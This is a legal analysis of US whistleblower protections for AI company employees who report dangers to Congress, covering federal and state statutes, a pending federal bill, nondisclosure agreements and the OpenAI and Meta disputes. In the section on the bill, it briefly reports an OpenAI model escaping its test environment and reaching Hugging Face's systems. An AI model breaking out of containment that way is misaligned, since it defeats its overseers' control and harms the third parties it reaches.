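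Anthropic publicly filed for a stock market listing on 26 October 2026, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its employees do not appear to gain Sarbanes-Oxley protection from the filing alone, but they should once the registration takes effect and the company has to report to the SEC. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that its technology could pose catastrophic risks to humanity. The company could cite this warning against an employee who says it hid a danger, but a general warning would not excuse a lie about a particular test.

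**The Dodd-Frank Act** (2010) offers more money but does not protect an employee who reports only to Congress. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the Act's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported a possible securities violation to the SEC. Digital Realty, a real estate trust, dismissed Paul Somers after he had complained to senior management but not to the SEC, so he could not sue for retaliation under the Act.

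If an employee of a listed AI company writes to the SEC first, Dodd-Frank also protects her later reports to Congress that Sarbanes-Oxley covers. If the company retaliates, she can sue directly in federal court, usually within six years, and win double back pay. Dodd-Frank would also protect an employee of a private AI company who reports to the SEC, since private companies can defraud their investors too, but it probably wouldn't protect a separate report to Congress.

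### Criminal penalties

Under 18 U.S.C. 1513(e), anyone who deliberately harms a person for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a possible federal crime can go to prison for up to ten years. The harm can include interfering with the person's job or livelihood. This is one of the few retaliation laws that also protect whistleblowers who are not employees.

But members of Congress and their staff are probably not law enforcement officers. The statute defines an officer as a federal official authorised to prevent, detect, investigate or prosecute offences, and congressional committees investigate to legislate. Gitau and colleagues also conclude that the statute does not cover reports to Congress. They say the same of reports to an attorney general, which seems wrong for the US Attorney General, whose department prosecutes federal crimes. A whistleblower with evidence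 of a crime can make the statute apply by giving the same information to the FBI.

A different statute, 18 U.S.C. 1505, makes it a crime to obstruct a congressional inquiry. A company that threatens an engineer to stop her from testifying could be violating this law. The law is less likely to help someone who sent an unsolicited email before any inquiry began. Under both statutes, the whistleblower depends on prosecutors to bring a case, and she does not get her job back if they win.

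### California

In California, home to much of the AI industry, Labor Code section 1102.5 protects employees in every industry who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of a federal, state or local law or regulation. It also forbids employers from retaliating against someone they believe has made a report or might make one. An employee can sue for damages, and the employer may owe a penalty of up to $10,000. If the employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the report, the court initially presumes that it retaliated.

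The section protects reports to a "government or law enforcement agency" and information given to "any public body conducting an investigation, hearing, or inquiry", but it does not mention Congress.

Congress is probably not a government agency in the ordinary legal sense. In *Hubbard v. United States* (1995), the Supreme Court held that a federal court was not a "department or agency" under a law against false statements, and rejected its earlier reasoning that "department" included Congress. The decision does not bind California judges interpreting a California law, and the state's supreme court has read section 1102.5 generously, but an employee would still be unwise to rely on the word "agency" alone.

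"Public body" is much more promising, because a Senate committee looking into an AI company is clearly a public body conducting an inquiry. An engineer who answers its questions or testifies should therefore have protection. Her first email to the committee is harder to classify, because the committee may not have opened an inquiry when she sent it. She can reduce the doubt by sending the same allegation to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission on the same day.

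California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at developers of the largest models. They can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public that results from a catastrophic risk. To count as catastrophic, a single incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who reports that a chatbot encourages self-harm may therefore not qualify, even if several people have died. A sales manager who learns of a catastrophic risk by accident may not qualify either.

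SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, "a federal authority", and certain people within the company. It does not define "a federal authority", so it is unclear whether the phrase includes Congress. Congress has authority, and the drafters chose a different word from the "agency" in section 1102.5. But "authority" often means a body that enforces rules, and the phrase comes right after the attorney general, a prosecutor, in the list. The broader reading seems better to me as a matter of plain English, though no published decision appears to have settled the question.

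SB 53 also helps indirectly by making it illegal to break some safety promises. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who reports such a violation can use section 1102.5 even if her job doesn't involve safety.

### New York and Illinois

Of the three states, New York gives an AI company employee who goes to Congress the clearest protection. It comes from section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers employees in general, former employees and some independent contractors. The state's AI law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires frontier developers to manage and report serious risks, but it does not appear to contain whistleblower protections of its own.

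Section 740 lists Congress, its members and their employees among the public bodies that can receive a report. It also covers a practice that the employee reasonably believes poses a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", even if the practice is legal. She must usually make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor first, but she can skip this step if, for example, the danger is imminent and serious, or she reasonably expects the supervisor to destroy evidence. If the employer retaliates, she has two years to sue for reinstatement, lost pay and legal fees, and for punitive damages in the worst cases.

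Several large AI companies have offices in both San Francisco and New York. If two teammates, one in each city, sent the same warning to the same senator, only the one in New York would have clear protection.

Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315, and an employee there may want to ask a lawyer whether it adds any protection for reports to Congress. Since January 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has covered substantial and specific dangers as well as illegal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes New York as the exception among states that mostly protect only reports of legal violations, but Illinois is now an exception too. The Illinois Act's weakness is that it refers to government agencies and official proceedings rather than naming Congress, which raises the same doubts as section 1102.5.

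### The laws compared

| Law | Who can use it | What they can report | Is Congress a protected recipient? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Employees of listed companies, their subsidiaries and contractors | Investor, mail, wire or bank fraud; breaches of SEC rules | Yes | Job back, back pay, other losses, legal fees |
| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Securities violations | Only after a report to the SEC, and only if Sarbanes-Oxley covers the disclosure | Job back, double back pay, legal fees |
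| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) | Anyone | Possible federal crimes | Probably not | Prosecution of the person who retaliated |
| California section 1102.5 | Employees | Violations of law | Probably, if a committee is conducting an inquiry | Damages, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California SB 53 | Safety staff at frontier developers | Catastrophic dangers; violations of SB 53 | Unclear | Court orders to stop retaliation, legal fees |
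| New York section 740 | Employees, former employees, some contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Yes | Job back, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers | Unclear | Job back, back pay, damages, legal fees |

Employees of federal contractors have a separate law that protects some reports to Congress, but it covers wrongdoing connected with federal contracts and grants.

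### Three people under current law

Sarbanes-Oxley protects an employee of a listed company who tells the Senate Banking Committee that executives lied to shareholders about a failed safety test, as long as she reasonably believes this was fraud. She should still write to the SEC before the company retaliates, because this adds Dodd-Frank's double back pay and longer deadline. Her main risk is missing the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, for example by spending seven months hoping the company will change its mind about dismissing her.

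An employee of a private AI company in San Francisco might tell the Senate Commerce Committee that her company runs AI agents with internet access and no working monitoring. If the company has broken no law and made no false promise, Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank would not protect her because nobody deceived an investor, and neither would section 1102.5 because she is not reporting a violation.

That leaves SB 53, which she can use if she works on safety risks, has good reason to think the agents could cause a catastrophe, and persuades a court that Congress is a federal authority. She can avoid the last requirement by also sending the report to the California attorney general, whom SB 53 names as a recipient. If she worked in New York, section 740 would probably protect her without her meeting any of these conditions, provided she had raised the problem with a supervisor or had a good reason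 not to.

**An outside researcher** finds that a public chatbot gives detailed help with a dangerous task and sends the results to the House Science Committee. The company closes her account and tells the university department that employs her that it will no longer fund the department's research. The employment laws in the table give her no claim against the company because it never employed her. Section 1513(e) covers "any person", but she reported to Congress rather than a law enforcement officer, and may not have described a crime.

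An employee has better protection if the company sues her. The First Amendment right to petition the government limits lawsuits that punish people for approaching Congress. In California, she can also ask the court to dismiss early in the case any weak claims over her statements to a legislature, and to make the company pay her legal fees. These defences work best against claims such as defamation, and they do not make the company restore her access.

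### What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would change

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would give AI employees federal whistleblower protection whether or not they report investor fraud, and regardless of the state they work in. Congress has often written whistleblower laws one industry at a time. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* cites laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010.

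The bill would protect two kinds of report. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse in security that could let someone, including a foreign entity, acquire AI technology by theft or other illicit means. An example would be poor access controls on the computers that store a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. An "AI violation" can be either of two things:

- a violation of federal law related to, or committed during, the development, deployment or use of AI
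- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

The second would cover dangerous but legal conduct. The employee would only need to reasonably believe that she was reporting a vulnerability or a violation.

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It would protect reports to any member or committee of Congress, the Attorney General, or a federal regulatory or law enforcement agency. It would also protect reports within the company to a supervisor or someone with authority to investigate or stop the misconduct, as well as testimony and help with official investigations.

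Under the bill, an employer could not dismiss, demote, suspend, threaten, blacklist or harass someone for a protected report. The whistleblower would first complain to the Labor Department and could then go to federal court, where she could have a jury trial, according to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 1792*. She could win back her job and receive double back pay with interest, compensation for other losses, and legal costs. According to Gitau and colleagues, she would have six years from the retaliation to bring a claim, or three years from discovering the relevant facts if that is later, with an absolute limit of ten years.

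An employment contract could not waive these rights, and an agreement signed before the dispute could not force an employee into arbitration. Arbitration is usually private, so this ban would also make it harder for a company to keep retaliation secret.

| | Current law | Under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Employee of a listed company reporting investor fraud | Strong protection, with a 180-day deadline unless she also told the SEC | Double back pay and a much longer deadline without a report to the SEC, if the fraud is related to AI |
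| Employee of a private company reporting a lawful danger | Depends on her state, and in California on her job and the scale of the danger | Federal protection, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Outside researcher | Almost none | No change, unless she works for the company as a contractor |

Employees of private companies would gain the most from the bill. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate this with the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They argue it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body. The bill would probably have protected her if OpenAI had ignored the danger.

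But the bill would not protect every warning about AI. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2008), a federal appeals court said that judges deciding whether a danger is substantial and specific should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. If courts read the bill this way, an employee who reports nine days of missing monitoring has a good case. Her case would be weaker if she reported that her company's whole research programme could lead to human extinction in ten years, because a court may find that danger too remote or too general despite its seriousness.

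### The bill's progress in Congress

Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792; U.S. Congress, 2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), which handles employment law. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he could not schedule a vote on the bill himself.

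Supporters of the bill tried to persuade Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs HELP. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes a letter to Cassidy from 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center. But in June 2026, more than a year after the bill was introduced, Legisletter still listed the referral to HELP as its latest action.

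That month, according to Sayidali and colleagues, Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. This gave the protections their best chance of reaching a vote.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent before Congress went into recess (Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). Unanimous consent can bypass the committee and a recorded vote, but a single senator can block it (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*). The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt evidently failed.

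Legal 500 does not name an objector or give a reason, and it is unclear whether anyone objected on the Senate floor or in private beforehand. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. This makes a Republican objection to Grassley's bill plausible, but it is not evidence that a particular senator stopped it.

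As of early December 2026, neither chamber appeared to have passed the bill. It could still be added to the defence bill, though the additions that Lau and colleagues describe in their November roundup concern chip exports rather than whistleblowers. If the proposal doesn't pass before the new Congress convenes on 3 January, S. 1792 and its House companion, H.R. 3460, will lapse. A member would then have to reintroduce it, and in the Senate it would probably return to the HELP Committee, under a Democratic chair.

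### The FRONTIER Act

A broader AI bill could give employees another source of protection, or leave some worse off. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft contained its own whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Obernolte and Trahan later split it into separate bills, and the rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), introduced on 23 July.

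It is unclear whether the FRONTIER Act includes the whistleblower protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) lists the Act's requirements as public information about models, plans for severe risks, incident reports and independent reviews, but does not list protection for employees. Obernolte also co-sponsors the House version of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and could borrow its text if the FRONTIER Act lacks these protections.

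The omission would matter because the package could replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. If it replaced all of SB 53, safety staff in California would lose the protection that law gives them specifically. General employment laws such as California's section 1102.5 and New York's section 740 would be more likely to survive. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill to override only less strict state laws. Whether employees can keep relying on SB 53 could therefore depend on which version moves forward in 2027.

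### Proposals to strengthen the bill

The most detailed criticism of the bill comes from Gitau and colleagues, who work with two organisations that want it to pass. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which would require a whistleblower to show both that a danger existed and that the company handled it badly. The company running unmonitored agents, for example, could hold a meeting about the problem, add a sentence to its policy, and argue that it had responded, so the employee's report did not qualify. Gitau and colleagues would protect any report of a substantial and specific danger, whatever the company had done about it. This seems the most important change, since the current wording could weaken the protection for reports of lawful but dangerous practices that makes the bill valuable.

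They also want it to cover violations of state AI laws. The current text covers violations of federal law, and an employee would not be reporting one if she said her company broke the safety framework it published under SB 53. Luskin recommends covering breaches of a company's internal safety protocols, which would help with this problem and also cover promises that no state requires.

**Evaluators** can also fall outside these laws. AI companies sometimes give independent organisations early access to a model for testing. If this is a partnership rather than a paid contract, the testers are neither employees nor contractors of the AI company. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. This would help some outside researchers, but not the one who tested a public chatbot.

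**Injunctive relief** would let a court order a company to keep a whistleblower in her job while her case continues. Otherwise, she may win years later, when her skills are out of date and her savings are gone. Gitau and colleagues would base this on a California law that lets the state's labor commissioner ask a court for a temporary order after finding reasonable cause. They also cite as precedent the federal law that protects miners who raise safety concerns. For employees on work visas, they propose work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending. Without these, a dismissed engineer could have to leave the country before anyone hears her case.

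Gitau and colleagues propose **a ban on impeding reports**, which would make it unlawful to discourage a protected report, as an SEC rule already does for reports to that agency. The ban would apply before anyone has disclosed anything. The bill would prevent a company from enforcing a secrecy agreement against someone who had made a protected disclosure, but by then others might already have stayed silent for fear of the agreement.

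**Public disclosure** is their most controversial proposal. They would protect an employee who went to the press or the public if official channels had failed, if she reasonably believed using them would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. The protection would not cover classified information. Direct public disclosure has some precedent in American law, although they call it unprecedented. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with a federal air marshal who had told a reporter about cuts to security on flights. But he was a government employee, and extending the same protection to staff who hold an AI company's secrets would be a large step.

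Gitau and colleagues want the bill to count equity in back pay. They cite self-reported figures that put an Anthropic engineer's median pay at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If an engineer with that pay received half of it in equity and was out of work for a year, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if the court counted the equity and about half that if it did not. They also want fines of up to 1 percent of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, and criminal penalties for managers who deliberately retaliate.

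### Arguments against the bill

The bill's opponents do not appear to have published much, but its text is open to several objections.

One objection to the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act is that it covers too much. An "AI violation" includes any breach of federal law related to the use of AI, and more and more office work involves a chatbot. An employee who reported an ordinary tax or employment violation could claim the bill's protection, including double back pay, because a manager had used AI to draft the paperwork. Congress could solve this by requiring a closer connection between the AI and the harm.

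Companies may also object that safety is often a matter of judgement. Researchers disagree about whether a model is ready to release, and an employee who loses the argument could take it to Congress. If the company later dismissed her for poor work, it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her even if she had not gone to Congress. Some managers would probably keep weak employees to avoid a lawsuit. But listed companies have had the same burden of proof under Sarbanes-Oxley since 2002. The bill would also require a reasonable belief in a specific danger, so a disagreement about a release date would not be enough.

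A third objection is that most congressional offices are not equipped to protect sensitive security information. The bill would let an employee report a security vulnerability to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and she may have to explain how someone could steal the company's technology. The objection is a good reason for Congress to provide a secure channel and tell employees to use it, but a weaker reason to let a company dismiss the employee who found the vulnerability.

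Finally, a senator could prefer to wait for one comprehensive AI law that sets safety rules and protects people who report violations. A single law would be simpler and would make it clearer to employees what to report. But Congress has not yet agreed on those rules, and in the meantime an employee who sees a dangerous practice has to decide whether to speak without knowing when the protection will arrive.

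## What can an AI employee lawfully give to Congress?

An AI company employee can usually tell Congress what worries her without committing a crime, though she may break a contract. Giving Congress the company's documents is much riskier, because she may have had no right to copy them. Testifying under a subpoena is the safest way to reveal confidential information, but she can't issue one herself. A law that bars her employer from retaliating against her for a report, such as by dismissing her, does not necessarily allow her to attach the company's files to it.

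### Describing a concern and handing over documents

If the engineer whose company ran AI agents without monitoring for nine days describes the gap to committee staff from memory, she hasn't taken anything from the company. The company could still accuse her of breaking her confidentiality agreement, since these agreements usually cover information in any form, and she could reveal a trade secret just by explaining it. But she can often leave the secrets out, because she can tell staff that the monitoring was off, for how long and who knew about it, which is what they need to know, without explaining how it works.

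If she sends the system logs, the company has more grounds for complaint and may be able to use its download records to prove exactly what she took. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011), an employee preparing a fraud claim on the government's behalf had copied almost 11 gigabytes of her employer's files. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, upheld a judgment against her for breaking her confidentiality agreement. The court saw some merit in an exception for whistleblowers but said no such exception would excuse copying on that scale.

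The case is another reason to give Congress a list of documents instead of the documents themselves, as the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds recommends. The office also advises sources "to limit liability" by summarising anything they are barred from releasing, and to focus the first meeting on the consequences for the public. The engineer should leave secret project names off her list, because a title can be confidential too.

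### What a subpoena changes

If a committee subpoenas the engineer, she has a legal duty to answer. Refusing can be a crime punishable by up to a year in jail. A private contract cannot cancel that duty, and many confidentiality agreements allow disclosures that the law requires. Committees therefore sometimes subpoena people who are willing to talk, which lawyers call a "friendly subpoena".

A subpoena protects an employee only in part. Many agreements require her to warn the company before she answers one, so the company learns who the source is and has time to object. A subpoena also covers only what the committee asks for, so she should help staff write the questions. If she copied files unlawfully before the subpoena, it does not make the copying lawful. She may have a constitutional right to refuse questions whose answers could incriminate her, but she needs to consult a lawyer before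 relying on it.

The bigger problem is timing. A chair will rarely issue a subpoena for an allegation that nobody has explained, so the engineer has to describe her concern voluntarily first, when she has the least protection. For many sources, the best outcome is a subpoena to the company for its records, which does not involve the source.

A written request from a committee may help when a subpoena isn't available, and an employee has nothing to lose by asking for one. Under section 1670.11 of California's Civil Code, a contract made since 2019 cannot waive a person's right to testify in a legislative proceeding about the other party's alleged crimes or sexual harassment, if the person testifies in response to a subpoena or a written request from "the legislature." That term may mean only California's legislature, and the section does not cover testimony about conduct that is dangerous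 but legal.

### How far does an agreement bind someone who talks to Congress?

A nondisclosure agreement forbids revealing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true and based on public facts. A former employee who tells a senator that the company is reckless may break a non-disparagement agreement without revealing any secrets.

No general federal statute appears to void all private agreements that would stop someone from talking to Congress. Employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud are in the best position, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allows them to report it to Congress and says no agreement can waive their rights under it. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make contracts that stop safety staff from making the reports it protects, but whether those include reports to Congress again depends on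 whether Congress is "a federal authority".

Everyone else has to rely mainly on public policy. In *Town of Newton v. Rumery* (1987), the Supreme Court restated the principle that a promise is unenforceable if the harm to public policy outweighs the interest in enforcing it. A federal appeals court took this approach in *EEOC v. Astra USA* (1996) when it stopped a drug company from using settlement agreements to prevent employees talking to the federal agency that investigates workplace discrimination.

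The argument also applies to Congress. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court reasoned that a legislature cannot legislate wisely without information, which it often has to get from others. Congress can't subpoena a record it has never heard of, which weakens the reply a company could make that subpoenas leave no need for anyone to break a promise. I think a court would be most likely to excuse a short, confidential description of a serious danger, and least likely to excuse thousands of files or a press conference. An employee may find out whether her disclosure is excused only after the company has sued her.

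The rule for reports to the SEC is clearer. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, prohibits anyone from impeding a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower rewards.

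But the rule does not cover conversations with Congress, or dangers unrelated to securities law. Enforcement is up to the SEC. The rule has still influenced company contracts, many of which now include an exception for reports to government agencies. An employee should check whether the exception in her agreement mentions Congress or a "legislative body", because "agency" alone may not cover Congress.

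### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company that can take away an employee's equity may not need to sue to enforce an agreement. AI companies pay much of their staff's wages in equity, and employees generally assume that vested equity is theirs. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, and that those who refused could lose vested equity. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed.

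Daniel Kokotajlo, who had researched governance and forecasting at OpenAI, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. His refusal kept him free to criticise the company, though it would not have released him from confidentiality terms he had accepted as an employee. He could tell a senator that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's approach to safety, but he still had to be careful about describing an unreleased model.

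After the press coverage, OpenAI said that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so, and it released most former employees from their non-disparagement obligations. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public in an open letter, complaining that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The next month, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities.

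Even if a court would have refused to enforce OpenAI's agreement against someone who spoke to Congress, an employee who lost her equity would have had to sue to get it back. The threat works because few people will risk most of their savings on an untested legal argument. It can work even if the company cancels no equity, because employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale, and they may worry about being left out of the next one.

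In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *ICYMI* (2025), Chuck Grassley said that nondisclosure agreements stop people who know something is wrong from coming to Congress. But he said his AI Whistleblower Protection Act was not about "upending any non-disclosure agreements", so companies could keep secrecy terms that do not waive the Act's protections.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and Meta

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook, now Meta, from 2011 until it dismissed her in 2017. She then signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and a clause sending disputes to arbitration, a private alternative to court. Meta has argued that she accepted $780,000 as part of the deal (Eslinger, 2026, *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*).

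In March 2025, Sarah Wynn-Williams was about to publish *Careless People*, a memoir that accuses Meta's executives of misconduct. Meta asked for an emergency arbitration. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that the arbitrator, Nicholas Gowen, held a hearing that her publisher attended but she did not. Her lawyers say Meta sent the notice to an email address she had not used for years.

Gowen ruled for Meta on 12 March. Selendy Gay's *Motion to Vacate Interim Arbitration Award and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a court filing by one of her law firms, sets out the order's terms. She and anyone she controls, including her lawyers, had to:

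- make no "disparaging, critical or otherwise detrimental comments" about Meta
- stop promoting the book
- stop publishing or distributing it, as far as she could
- retract her earlier criticisms and not repeat them

The order did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Gowen issued the order without first deciding whether the book was true, which didn't matter because a non-disparagement clause can cover true statements.

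Her lawyers objected that members of Congress, the British Parliament and the European Parliament had asked to speak to her, according to a CNN report carried by KRDO. On 31 March Gowen refused to lift the order. Her lawyers said he suggested that she could not have "informal discussions with legislators", because the legislators would be free to repeat her allegations in public.

Wynn-Williams testified anyway, before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism on 9 April 2025. In her written testimony, she accused Meta's executives of lying to employees, shareholders, Congress and the public about their dealings with the Chinese Communist Party (Wynn-Williams, 2025). Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's Republican chairman, told the hearing that Meta had "stopped at absolutely nothing" to prevent her testimony, according to a transcript by Tech Policy Press. Meta has called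 her book "divorced from reality" and full of false claims, Fortune (2026) reports.

The dispute continued after the hearing. In the arbitration, Meta is seeking $50,000 for each breach of the non-disparagement clause. In March 2026 it also asked for sanctions of $1,500 for each alleged breach of the order, plus legal fees and any income she had made from the events in question, which were public appearances in Britain, not her Senate testimony. Her lawyers say she had told the organisers beforehand that she could not discuss Meta or the book.

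In May 2026, she sat silently through a panel at the Hay Festival, a literary event in Wales. Meta denied silencing her, saying, "This is an arbitrator's order, not Meta deciding to silence anyone" (quoted in Mediaite's *‘Hostage Situation’*). This defense is only partly convincing, since Meta had asked for the order. In June, Meta asked for more sanctions over the festival, arguing that publicity about her silence had increased sales of the book.

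Wynn-Williams sued in federal court on 25 June to overturn the order and stop the arbitration. Three weeks later, Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, that his subcommittee was investigating whether anyone had obstructed its inquiry into Meta (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Demands Accountability from Meta for Retaliatory Lawfare Treatment of Whistleblower*, 2026). He asked for Meta's legal bills in the arbitration, any records of it monitoring Wynn-Williams, and the name of every employee against whom it had tried to enforce a similar agreement since 2016.

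On 4 September, a judge ruled that she had waived her challenge in court by taking part in the arbitration for over a year (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Facebook Exec Must Arbitrate Memoir Publicity Fight*). The arbitrator had scheduled a full hearing for October 2026. No result appeared to be public as of early December.

The order did not keep her testimony from the Senate, which is encouraging for other sources. But if Gowen's view of "informal discussions" is right, the order made it harder for her to be invited, because staff rarely invite a witness they have not spoken to. An AI employee under a similar order might be allowed to testify but unable to explain beforehand why her testimony matters.

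The ruling also shows that someone who defends herself in an arbitration for a year may lose the right to object to it. Anyone who thinks an arbitration is improper should therefore ask a lawyer at once whether to challenge it in court.

### Trade secrets

AI companies can claim many things as trade secrets, including training methods, unreleased test results and the design of their safeguards. If an employee reveals one, the company may sue her, and in serious cases prosecutors can charge her with theft. But federal law gives whistleblowers an immunity, 18 U.S.C. 1833(b), which Congress added in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It protects against both criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret laws. To qualify, someone must disclose the secret:

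- in confidence
- to a federal, state or local government official, directly or indirectly, or to a lawyer
- solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law

A separate part of the immunity covers documents filed under seal in a lawsuit or other proceeding.

The statute does not define "government official", but I think the immunity probably covers disclosures to members of Congress. They are federal officials in the ordinary sense, and the federal bribery statute defines "public official" to include both them and employees of every branch. A company might argue that Congress did not use that definition here, and that officials who investigate violations of law are usually regulators or prosecutors. There is also a good argument that the immunity covers disclosures to committee staff, either because they are officials themselves or because someone who tells a chair's staff is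 telling the chair "indirectly". No published decision appears to settle either question.

A lawyer is a safer first recipient because the statute names lawyers. The engineer can show her lawyer the confidential details, and the lawyer can work out how much a committee needs. The statute does not name journalists or nonprofits. Revealing a trade secret at a public hearing would also fall outside its protection, because the disclosure would not be "in confidence".

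The purpose test is a greater obstacle for AI employees. If the engineer's company broke no law by running its agents without monitoring, she is not reporting a suspected violation, however dangerous the agents were. She would be reporting one if the company had promised to monitor them in a safety framework it published under SB 53. She only has to suspect a violation, not be right about it. But if she also asks the committee to write a new law, her purpose may not be "solely" to report a violation. She would do better to put her proposals for legislation in a separate message with no trade secrets.

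The AI Whistleblower Protection Act does not appear to change this immunity. If it passed in its current form, an employee who reported a danger that broke no law could be protected from dismissal, but it would still be unclear whether her employer could sue her for revealing trade secrets in the same report.

The immunity also applies only to trade secret law, so a company might still sue for breach of contract. An employee may have to prove that she qualifies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance employee had given company documents to his lawyer. A federal court refused to dismiss the company's trade secret claim because it did not yet have the facts to decide whether he was immune.

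Employers are supposed to mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements signed or updated since May 2016. If they leave it out, they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from that employee under the federal trade secret law. An employee can check her contract for this notice.

### Congress can keep leaked papers, but its source is exposed

The Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause protects members of Congress from being questioned "in any other Place" about their legislative work. It prevents most lawsuits over that work and lets members refuse many demands for evidence. The protection belongs to Congress, so a source benefits only indirectly.

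*Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp. v. Merrell Williams* (Silberman, 1995) illustrates the difference. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a Kentucky law firm that represented the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, copied confidential papers from the company's cases. The law firm sued him in September 1993, and a court ordered him to return the papers and not to reveal anything he had learned on the job.

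The following spring, some of the papers reached a House subcommittee through a lawyer who was suing tobacco companies. The papers suggested that Brown & Williamson's executives had known 30 years earlier that smoking was addictive and dangerous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen Don't Have to Return Tobacco Documents, Court Rules* (1995). The company subpoenaed two members who had copies, Henry Waxman and Ron Wyden, for the case against Williams.

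The members won in *Maddox v. Williams*, where Judge Greene (1994) threw out the subpoenas, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, agreed. The appeals court held that a private litigant cannot force Congress to hand over papers from its investigative files, even if a third party stole them, as long as members took no part in the theft. It explained that a committee's documents offer clues to what the committee is doing. The D.C. Circuit (2021) relied on the case when it turned down a campaign group that wanted subpoenas from an impeachment inquiry.

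The ruling did not protect Williams, who still faced the lawsuit and the order. Wyden had promised confidentiality to whoever supplied the papers, and the members argued that enforcing the subpoenas would discourage future sources. The judges were not persuaded, because they did not want to "encourage Americans to steal other Americans' documents". They assumed the papers were stolen, partly because Waxman had said so in a radio interview, so a source might reasonably ask a member's office not to speculate publicly about how it got its evidence.

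The members' protection has limits too. The court doubted that Congress could always keep stolen property, and left open whether the owner could get it back. It also raised the possibility that prosecutors could charge members with knowingly receiving stolen goods. A committee lawyer therefore has good reason to refuse an AI company's files.

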